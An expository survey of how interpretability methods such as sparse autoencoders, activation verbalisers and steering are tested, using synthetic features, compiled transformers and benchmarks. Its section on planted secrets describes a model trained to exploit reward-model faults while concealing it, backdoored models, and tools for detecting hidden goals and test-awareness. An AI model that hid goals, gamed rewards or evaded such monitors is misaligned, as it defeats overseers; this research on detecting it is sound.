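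Comparing features with labels also can't identify those that respond to properties nobody has labeled. In Simon and Zou's study, Swiss-Prot annotations accounted for fewer than 20% of the latents. The others might be noise, fragments of familiar properties, or patterns that biologists have not yet described, and a low score against the existing annotations can't distinguish these possibilities. When the researchers examined one group of latents without a Swiss-Prot match, they found that it responded to a known family of enzymes.

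*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) argues that autoencoders are most valuable for finding unknown concepts. According to the paper, the negative results mostly concern known concepts, for which a probe is the natural tool, while the positive results come from searches for unknown ones. This distinction would explain why latents were good at revealing faulty datasets but poor at replacing probes. It also means that the most promising use of autoencoders is the hardest to check against existing labels. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar pattern has to measure it in some new way, as biologists can by changing an amino acid and testing the protein.

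## Tests on systems whose features are known in advance

Experimenters can also test an interpretability method on a system they have built from features they chose. They apply the method without using their knowledge of those features, then compare its results with what they put in. They can see exactly which features, if any, the method missed, and change one property of the system at a time to find out why.

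These systems range from artificial activations, which come from a formula instead of a network, to full language models trained to have a secret fact or goal. The more realistic the system, the less its makers know about its features. They know every feature's direction and its value on every input when the activations are artificial, but they may know only that a language model learned the fact or goal, not which neurons or directions represent it.

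### The toy model of superposition

The best-known artificial system is the small network that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. It compresses a list of n numbers, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each of the n input numbers is a feature by definition. W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the smaller space. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, so the network reads each feature along the direction it used to store it. Training minimises the total, over all inputs and features, of

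Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

With two equally important features and only one number to store them in, we can work out by hand when superposition reduces the error. The network can store the first feature perfectly and always output the average value of the second, or it can store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias, so that h = x₁ − x₂. With opposite directions, if only the first feature is present, at 0.8, h is 0.8 and the network correctly outputs (0.8, 0). If only the second is present, at 0.6, h is −0.6 and the output is (0, 0.6), also correct. If both are present at these values, h is 0.2 and the output is (0.2, 0), which is wrong for both features.

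Suppose each feature is present independently with probability q = 1 − S. The average loss is q/3 − q²/4 for the first option and q²/3 for the opposite directions, so superposition gives a lower loss whenever q is below 4/7. If each feature is present on one input in ten, the losses are 0.031 and 0.003.

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in larger versions. In one experiment, the network had to store 20 features in five numbers, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always present, the network stored the five most important at right angles to one another and did not store the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, at first in opposite pairs. A version without the ReLU stored only the top five, no matter how sparse the features were.

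In these networks, superposition is a fact about the system and not just one possible interpretation, because the experimenters supplied the features and so know what they are. Elhage and colleagues had no ground truth for features, so they made synthetic data with the properties they believed real features to have: features are sparse, they outnumber the neurons and, as Bereska and Gavves also note, some matter more than others. The experiments show what a small network does with such features, but not whether text or images consist of them, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

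Later work has varied these properties, but researchers still have to assume them. For example, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives all features the same importance and lets some occur more often than others. It distinguishes partial superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but leaves some out, from the representation of all n features. The input is still defined as a list of features.

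### 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions

The toy model shows that superposition can arise, but not whether a sparse autoencoder can undo it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this without a network, by generating activations directly. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and computed each activation as

x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

Here f is a direction, b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and c is a random strength, typically around 1. On average, 20 features were present at a time. Earlier synthetic tests typically used about two features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension, to match the size of the dictionaries that researchers train on real models.

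They then trained TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK autoencoders. BatchTopK is like TopK but applies its limit to a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others. Each autoencoder had the correct number of latents, 3,200, and the correct target for how many should be active, 20. Nobody knows the correct settings for a real model.

When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, for instance, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to any latent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on every activation allows fewer alternative descriptions.

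In a more realistic version, the chance that a feature was present ranged from about 6% to 3 in a million. All four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, almost all of them for the most common features.

An autoencoder can miss so many features and still reconstruct fairly well because some features occur much more often than others. In this version, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, so an autoencoder that finds only those captures most of what there is to reconstruct. Explained variance therefore could not distinguish a dictionary with nearly 1,400 of the true directions from one with about 250.

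The test is harder because the directions overlap, which can make absent features seem to be present. If 20 features of strength 1 are present, the reading along an absent feature's direction has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or about 0.45. By chance, about 40 of the 3,180 absent features will have a reading of at least 1. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions could still be found. The failures of the other three are compatible with the uniqueness theorems, which apply to exact or nearly optimal dictionaries and do not guarantee that training will produce one.

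### Features with hierarchy and correlation

The features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial system occur independently of one another, which is probably not true of features in real networks. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial system in which the occurrence of one feature can depend on that of others. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present at a time.

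Of these features, 10,880 form 128 family trees. Each tree has one feature at the top, four below it, 16 below those and 64 at the bottom. A feature can be present only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal". It also tends to be stronger when its parent is stronger. Two children of the same parent never occur together, just as one animal cannot be both a dog and a bird. The other 5,504 features belong to no tree.

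Weaker correlations link features throughout the system. The program draws correlated random numbers from a bell curve, one for each feature. It marks a feature as present if its number exceeds a threshold chosen to give that feature's target frequency. It then applies the rules of the trees. The target frequencies range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each, and tested how well each latent detected the feature whose direction it matched best. The best kind, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the right labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so a suitable direction could detect those features well. Kantamneni and colleagues had also found that ordinary probes outperformed autoencoders on real models, but they could not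 check there whether the autoencoders had found the model's features.

The most informative failure came from matching pursuit, a design that chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution from the activation before choosing the next. It gave the best reconstructions but matched the true features poorly. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions, since the same features overlap more in a smaller space. With more overlap, the other designs reconstructed the activations less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed them better, but its matches to the true features got worse. Apparently it was using accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstructions. A researcher comparing designs by explained variance would have chosen matching pursuit, and could not have discovered the mistake this way on a real model, because its true features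 are unknown.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that their autoencoders fell short even though every feature was a direction by construction. They blame the autoencoders and how they train, whereas a common defence of autoencoders that do badly on language models is that the models' features may not be directions. Their argument is mostly convincing, but their autoencoders had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, which encourages a latent to blend several features. They chose this size deliberately, because they expect autoencoders for language models always to be too small. The results don't show how much of the problem a larger dictionary would solve. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, three of the four designs failed even though the dictionaries were the right size.

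### Testing the tests

A planted answer can also show whether a score measures what researchers think it does. Chanin used one in his audit of SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. He examined six of its scores, including two that work by setting latents to zero:

- *Spurious correlation removal*, or SCR, starts with a probe trained on deliberately biased data. If every doctor in the data is male, for example, the probe confuses profession with gender. The test sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears.
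- *Targeted probe perturbation*, or TPP, starts with a separate probe for each of several related categories, such as professions. It finds the N latents whose removal does most damage to one probe, and the score is high if removing them leaves the other probes largely unharmed.

The interpretability score varied little when Chanin scored one autoencoder five times, but some of the other scores varied much more. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single scores must differ by about 3.9s before the difference is significant at the usual 95% level. (The factor is 2.78, which allows for having only five scores, times √2, because both of the scores being compared are noisy.)

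| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference in scores is almost as large as the score itself, so running the test once on each of two autoencoders gives very little evidence about which is better.

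Next, Chanin checked whether scores improved as autoencoders trained. He trained four substantially different autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored 28 snapshots of each. With N = 500, both SCR and TPP fell during training. With the usual setting of N = 10, SCR still fell for two of the four.

The scores also ranked the autoencoders differently. For the four that differed substantially, the average rank correlation between scores was 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For four similar versions of one design, it was only 0.08. Of the 34 measures Chanin compared on these similar versions, only seven distinguished them better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. Yet developers usually need to compare similar versions, because most improvements to a design are small.

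A score can be stable and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and built artificial equivalents of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. He compared each score with how closely the latents' directions matched the true feature directions. He also tested a perfect dictionary, made of the 4,096 most common true directions, with the exact value of each feature on every input.

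With N = 10, the perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. This may be because a perfect dictionary needs only one latent for the unwanted property, so most of the ten that the test removes represent something else. Among the trained autoencoders, those with better matches tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.65. But with N = 500 the correlation fell to −0.64, so better matches tended to score lower. Even with N = 10, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the design of the artificial features.

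At its usual setting, TPP had almost no correlation with the quality of the match (−0.03). The correlation was higher (0.42) for groups of rare features that the autoencoders had no room to represent, although a good score should not respond to those features at all. Sparse probing was more reliable, with correlations of up to 0.87 on features within the autoencoders' range, but the test was too easy. With 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between the latents and the true directions ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79.

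Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The case against SCR is strong because it failed two independent checks. It can fall during training on a real model, and it can penalise a perfect answer on an artificial one. Favourable results are less conclusive because his training experiments used only one language model and, as he acknowledges, a score can pass every check and may still be wrong about real models.

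### Microprocessors and compiled programs

Artificial activations have features but do not compute anything, so to test whether a method can explain a computation, researchers need a working system they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers can explain the chip completely, from its transistors to the instructions it executes. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on the simulated chip and analysed it with methods neuroscientists use on brains.

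Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time and found some whose loss stopped one game but not the other two. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needed might be part of a circuit that adds numbers, which matters to that game because of how its program uses the circuit. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore misdescribe its function. They also found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, although these transistors did not directly generate that brightness.

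Defining a feature as something that predicts a concept and affects the behaviour associated with it can produce misleading labels. A transistor could meet both conditions for "Donkey Kong" because the researchers had only three games to compare. With hundreds of programs, they would probably have found that the same transistor mattered to many of them, making the label less plausible. The example shows that a method can find real, repeatable effects and still miss how a system works. Similar methods need not fail on neural networks, which learn their organisation from data and may divide computation differently.

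Researchers have also made transformers whose computations they know. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a compiler that converts a short program into transformer weights. For example, a program might calculate what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". For the input "x a x c", the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. One variable in the program records whether the current token is "x" (1, 0, 1 and 0 for this input), and another holds the running share. The compiled transformer stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so a tester knows where both should appear.

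Tracr's clean weights are also its main weakness as a test, because ordinary training does not usually produce weights like them. InterpBench, by Rohan Gupta and colleagues (2024), instead trains transformers to follow known programs. During training, the researchers swap internal values between inputs and reward the network when its output changes as the program's would. They also train it not to use components that have no role in the program. Because the weights come from training, they are more like those of an ordinary model.

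These transformers are most useful for testing methods that look for a network's *circuit*, the set of components that carries out a task. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that InterpBench does not apply directly to sparse autoencoders. Knowing which component holds a variable does not provide a full list of the directions that a dictionary should contain.

### Language models with planted secrets

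Nobody can write down the whole computation of a large language model, but experimenters can train a model to have a particular secret and ask investigators to find it. In one elaborate example, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden goal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used this model to test a new tool.

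The model first learned from invented documents about a nonexistent University of Oxford study. The documents described 52 faults in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The faults included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. In a second stage, the model learned to exploit 47 of these faults and conceal that it was doing so. An investigator succeeds by discovering the model has learned that its odd habits exploit documented faults in reward models, not just by noticing a habit such as putting chocolate in an omelette.

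Bricken and colleagues had earlier used this setup to show that an AI investigator could solve the task using a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not using one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have helped mainly by letting the investigator search for incriminating documents. An investigator of a real model may not know which documents to include in the autoencoder's training data.

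Individual neurons may also help with such investigations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a modified model with the same neuron in the original. Some of the modified models had backdoors, which are behaviours that a particular input triggers. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours without training a dictionary.

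Experimenters can also plant a concept temporarily by adding its direction to a model's activations, then asking whether the model notices anything. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in 2025. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes the result as evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write, more cautiously, that models can sometimes report the content of what researchers inject. The experimenters know exactly which direction they added, but whether it represents the intended concept depends on how they made it.

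### Translating activations into text

Several recent tools train a language model to describe activations in ordinary language. An *activation oracle* receives an activation and answers a researcher's questions about it. A *natural language autoencoder*, the tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, needs no questions. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z of less than 500 tokens. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Both train to reduce the squared error

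‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

so the text has a role similar to that of the latents in a sparse autoencoder. Before this training, both models learn from summaries written by Claude, which helps keep the explanations readable.

*Natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language introduction from Anthropic, explains why the method relies on reconstruction. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers cannot check an explanation directly. Instead, they count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Explained variance is the same kind of substitute for a direct check on sparse autoencoders, and the two measures have a similar weakness. The explanations from natural language autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance, but they also made many false claims about the text the model was reading. Reconstruction improved steadily during training, while the rate of false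 claims stayed roughly the same.

Many of the false claims were close to the truth. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. All these checks covered claims about the input text, so they may not apply to claims about the model's thoughts.

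The planted goal allowed a more direct test. AI investigators that could talk to the model and use the natural language autoencoder identified the hidden goal without access to training data. In a typical successful run, the investigator prompted the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found explanations that described this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders trained on similar general text did not reliably help. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

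Success depended on the choice of layer. The output of an autoencoder trained at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Investigators who could search only the first stage's training data, which included the invented documents, did well without the new tool and no better with it. The tool did help those who could search the data from every stage, and who mostly looked in the later ones. An AI grader judged the investigators' reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had changed its instructions so that it gave credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought an earlier version had undervalued.

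A more serious difficulty is that the verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden goal, so its own weights already encoded that goal. It may have decoded the goal from the activation, or the activation may have triggered an answer already stored in its weights. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone claiming that the activation represented the goal at that moment, though it matters little to an investigator who only wants to find the goal.

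*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that tools of this kind often report their own knowledge instead of that of the model they are examining, and that existing benchmarks for them can be solved from the conversation alone, without the model's activations. Planted secrets that never appear in the conversation are therefore especially valuable as tests. Activation oracles have recovered some of these secrets.

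*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that avoids the problem of shared knowledge. The test uses twelve models, each trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. The verbalisers were trained only on the original models, so their weights did not contain the secrets. The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text, depending on the model.

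A verbaliser might still produce "moon" by reconstructing the model's hints from the activations and solving the riddle itself. But the user's message and the surrounding formatting were identical for all three secrets in each original model, so reconstructing the text cannot account for the right word if it appears in an explanation before the model has given any hints. The hit rate at those early positions, compared with how often the same word appears in explanations for models with a different secret, is therefore better evidence than the overall hit rate.

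To make the descriptions more accurate, *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes reconstructing the source text from an activation before describing the activation. One version, based on a model with 4 billion weights, decoded activations from larger models better than verbalisers matched to those models did. Researchers can check the results against the source text. But because the answer is already in the text, success at this task does not show that a tool can find information that a model holds but does not output.

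Investigators often care most about what a model leaves unsaid, and usually nobody has planted it. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. They could not observe its beliefs, so they changed the situation in ways that should make suspicion more or less likely. The tool found signs of suspicion in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it found signs in more than 5% of transcripts, although on seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion. Rewriting the test questions to look more natural generally reduced the signs or left them unchanged. These results are good evidence that the measure responds to something related to suspicion. But on one evaluation, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model openly stated it, partly because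 the researchers examined only 50 tokens from each long transcript.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks into interpretable parts, towards work that can improve safety sooner, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic now runs monitors on its deployed models that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

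### When the makers' assumptions are wrong

The main objection to all these tests is that planted features have the form their makers chose. In the artificial systems, activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, which is also what sparse autoencoders assume. Success there may only show that a method works when its assumptions are true. SynthSAEBench, for instance, has no counterpart to the circular features that Engels and colleagues found in real models.

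In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier that convinced many researchers of it. He reports that nearly all the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data. He presents his view as a working hypothesis and believes it extends to much larger models. If he is right, artificial tests of superposition measure how well autoencoders solve a problem that rarely occurs in real networks.

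Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their system is a lower bound. If an autoencoder fails when the features are directions by construction, we can't expect it to succeed on a language model, where they may not be. This argument holds only if the artificial case is easier, which depends on the test. By a rough calculation, about 40 absent features at a time would seem to be fully present in Korznikov and colleagues' system. The figure is about 5 for Gemma-2-2B, if its features are as numerous and as active as the latents in Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders with 160 active at a time, and far fewer than one for SynthSAEBench. An autoencoder might therefore fail Korznikov and colleagues' test because of crowding that is less severe in a real model, but this wouldn't explain a failure on SynthSAEBench.

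SynthSAEBench could still be unrealistically hard in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so they had to choose these values without evidence. However, they found the same broad ranking of designs when they varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the trees. Several results also match what researchers had seen on language models, including Matryoshka's combination of good latents and mediocre reconstructions. This makes it more likely that the failures have the same causes in the benchmark and in language models.

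Testing a method only on an easy case can lead people to greatly overestimate it. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally common, but only 43% when some were more common than others and nothing else about them had changed.

The objection takes a different form for language models with planted secrets. The model is real, but a goal that researchers add in a separate stage of training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually. Shone and Dunlap found that this kind of additional training reuses functions that neurons already had, which is some reassurance. Even so, a tool's success rate on planted goals may not apply to goals that arise naturally. Suppose that one model in ten has a natural hidden goal, and that a tool finds 90% of planted goals and never raises a false alarm. If it also finds 90% of natural goals, a model that passes has about a 1%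 chance of having one. If it finds only half of them, the chance is about 5%.

Researchers can't measure the second rate without a set of models known to have developed hidden goals by themselves. Faults that arise naturally sometimes provide a partial check, when investigators later find the cause. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian. Output from the natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this suggestion to find faulty training data, which paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. Nobody had planted this fault, so the case doesn't depend on the assumptions of people who build test models. But it became known because the suggestion helped find the cause, and a success rate would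 also have to count the suggestions that did not.

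## Changing activations to test what a feature does

To find out what the rest of a network does with an activation, researchers change the activation while the network runs and see how the output changes.

Suppose a language model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe", and researchers suspect that one direction in its activations represents the continent. In a made-up example with two numbers per activation, let that direction be d = (0.6, 0.8). The activation at "Paris" is x = (5, 0), and the activation at "Tokyo" in another sentence is x′ = (4, 7). The dot product with d is 3 for Paris and 8 for Tokyo.

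### Removing, adding and swapping

Researchers can change the activation for Paris in three basic ways:

- *Removal* subtracts everything that lies along the direction: x − (d·x)d = (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4). The reading is now 0.
- *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction: x + αd. With α = 10, this gives (5, 0) + (6, 8) = (11, 8), and the reading is 13.
- *Swapping* replaces the reading with the one from another input: x + (d·x′ − d·x)d = (5, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (8, 4). The reading is now 8, as for Tokyo.

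All three changes leave the part of the activation at right angles to d unchanged. Removal sets the reading to 0, which isn't necessarily neutral. If cities normally have readings between 3 and 8, removal gives a city a reading that cities don't normally have. Researchers therefore often use mean ablation instead, which sets the reading to its average.

To steer with a latent from a sparse autoencoder, researchers often fix, or clamp, its value. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the procedure, which is to encode the activation x, change one latent's value from z to α, decode the result, and add back whatever the original reconstruction missed. The reconstruction cancels out, which leaves x + (α − z)d, where d is the latent's direction. Clamping therefore steers by an amount that depends on the latent's current value. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* recounts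 a demonstration in which Anthropic researchers clamped a latent named "transit infrastructure" to five times its maximum value. When asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, Claude 3 Sonnet then advised walking across the bridge instead of just walking.

If replacing the reading for Paris with the one for Tokyo changes the answer from "Europe" to "Asia", the direction affects the model's answer to this prompt. This does not show that "continent" is the right name for the direction, because Tokyo also differs from Paris in its country, language and longitude, and the model might work out the continent from any of these. Swapping the readings for Tokyo and Beijing would help distinguish continent from country. The swap should change nothing if the direction represents the continent, but it should change the answer to "Which country is this city in?" if the direction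 represents the country.

A failed intervention is also ambiguous. If removing the direction leaves the answer at "Europe", the network may not use the direction, or it may have another way to reach the same answer. A successful swap does not show that the network needs the direction. Joshi and colleagues distinguish sufficient components from necessary ones and recommend testing for both.

Interventions can still correct conclusions drawn from probes. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a language model's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became. They found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property did not indicate how much the model depended on it.

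### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

Replacing the whole activation for Paris with the one for Tokyo would probably change the continent the model gives, but it would also change the city's other attributes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can find a feature for one attribute that can be changed without affecting the others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities has a country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

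For each attribute, a method proposes a feature, and the researchers swap its value between two entities. They then calculate two scores:

- *Cause* is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the other entity's value, as when Paris moves to Asia.
- *Iso*, short for isolation, is the share of swaps that leave an answer about another attribute unchanged, as when people in Paris still speak French.

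The final score is the average of the two. An edit that never changed anything would score about 50%, because it would fail on Cause and pass on Iso. A complete replacement that always changed every attribute would also score about 50%, for the opposite reason.

The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, an older language model from Meta, on entities and on prompts that the methods had not seen in training:

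| Method | How it finds the feature | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Replaces everything | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal component analysis | A classifier picks components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | A classifier picks latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | Finds the directions whose removal most hinders a classifier | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Trains a subspace so that swaps change the target | 56.5% | 57.3% |
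| Multi-task DAS | Also trains it to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The autoencoder scored slightly less than an edit that did nothing. This is a poor result, but the comparison was hard on it. DAS trained directly on the outcomes of swaps, while the autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations. Its swaps also passed through an imperfect reconstruction, whereas the other methods could edit the activation without losing anything. (Later evaluations of autoencoders use RAVEL too, including the causal editing test on which Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders came close to trained ones.)

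Even the best method scored far below 100%, which may be partly due to the model itself. All five supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, although their training objectives differed. Language and continent were easier to separate. In one case, swapping a subspace for the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that some attributes may not be separable in the model, which would itself be informative about how the model organises its knowledge.

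Perfect isolation may not be desirable. A city's country determines its continent, so a model that works out the continent from the country would also place Paris in Asia if its country were changed to Japan. RAVEL would count this as a failure of isolation, even though the changed feature might be exactly the one the model uses for the country.

### Dictionaries built from known variables

RAVEL starts from facts that people find meaningful, but the model may compute with different variables. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) chose a task whose computation researchers had already studied in detail. GPT-2 Small reads sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and has to supply "Mary". Earlier work had found that the network relies mainly on three variables: the recipient's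 name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

The researchers used these variables to build a dictionary by hand. The vector for a value is the average activation of all sentences with that value, minus the average of all sentences. Suppose the overall average is (1, 1), sentences with Mary as the recipient average (3, 1), and those with John as the recipient average (1, 4). The vector for Mary is then (2, 0) and the vector for John is (0, 3). To change the recipient from Mary to John, one subtracts the first and adds the second:

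x + (0, 3) − (2, 0).

To find out what the edit should achieve, the researchers ran a real sentence with the new name through the model and copied its activation into the original run. They then checked whether their edit led to the same next word as the copied activation.

For sparse autoencoders, the researchers allowed an edit to remove one latent and add another. They did not require a latent to match any of the three variables, because an autoencoder might divide the task in a different but equally useful way. This made it possible to pass the test without separating the variables. If an autoencoder had one latent for every combination of names and word order, swapping a single latent would replace the entire sentence, and the edit would appear to work perfectly. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

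Standard autoencoders did much worse than the handmade dictionary. TopK autoencoders were competitive with it, as were gated ones, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how active it is. A standard autoencoder did much worse when the researchers froze its decoder at its random starting values, so learning the directions does improve results on this test.

The good results came from autoencoders trained only on sentences from this task. The TopK version had exactly three active latents, matching the number of known variables. In the more favourable setting, the procedure could choose the latents that brought the activation closest to the desired one. These choices make the comparison with the handmade dictionary fairer, but they require already knowing what the autoencoder should find. Standard autoencoders trained on general text did worse than those trained on the task.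 The study therefore shows that autoencoders can find useful variables under favourable conditions, but it doesn't show that a general-purpose autoencoder contains them.

### Steering against simple baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on 500 concepts in each of four layers, two from Gemma-2-2B and two from Gemma-2-9B. The steered model answered ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

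score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a rating of 0 on anything scores 0. A method therefore gains nothing by filling the text with the concept and ignoring the instruction. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detected the concepts in text:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
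| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder latent with the concept's name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest methods, takes the average activation of examples with the concept, subtracts the average of examples without it, and uses the result as a direction. It outperformed autoencoder latents on both tests. Prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, was the best way to steer. LoRA, a form of additional training that takes little compute, scored 0.615.

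How well a method steered was largely unrelated to how well it detected. Using labelled examples to choose a latent raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The linear probe was nearly the best method for detection but one of the worst for steering.

A direction that detects a concept well can be the wrong direction for steering. Suppose a concept shifts activations by (1, 0), and an unrelated property shifts them by (1, 1). The direction (1, −1) is a good detector of the concept because the unrelated property doesn't affect the reading along it. But steering along it also lowers the second number, which the concept never changes. If the unrelated property is equally common with and without the concept, subtracting the mean activation without the concept from the mean with it gives (1, 0), the right direction for steering.

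AxBench took its concepts from the automatic names of the autoencoder latents, so a wrong name lowered a latent's score even if the latent had a clear but different effect. Wu and colleagues accept that bad names explain part of the poor performance. Later studies support this explanation. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish latents that match the input from latents that influence the output. Each latent's direction raises the probability of certain tokens. A latent has a high input score if it is active on those tokens, and a high output score if steering with it makes the model produce them. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

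Jørgensen and Hansen named latents for Gemma-2-9B by comparing them with the tags people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each site, they kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag, such as "baseball". They chose a separate steering strength for each latent. Steering with these latents then worked about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. Dropping the requirement that a latent have a high output score made only a modest difference, so in this study the names that fitted the text best also tended to fit the latent's effect.

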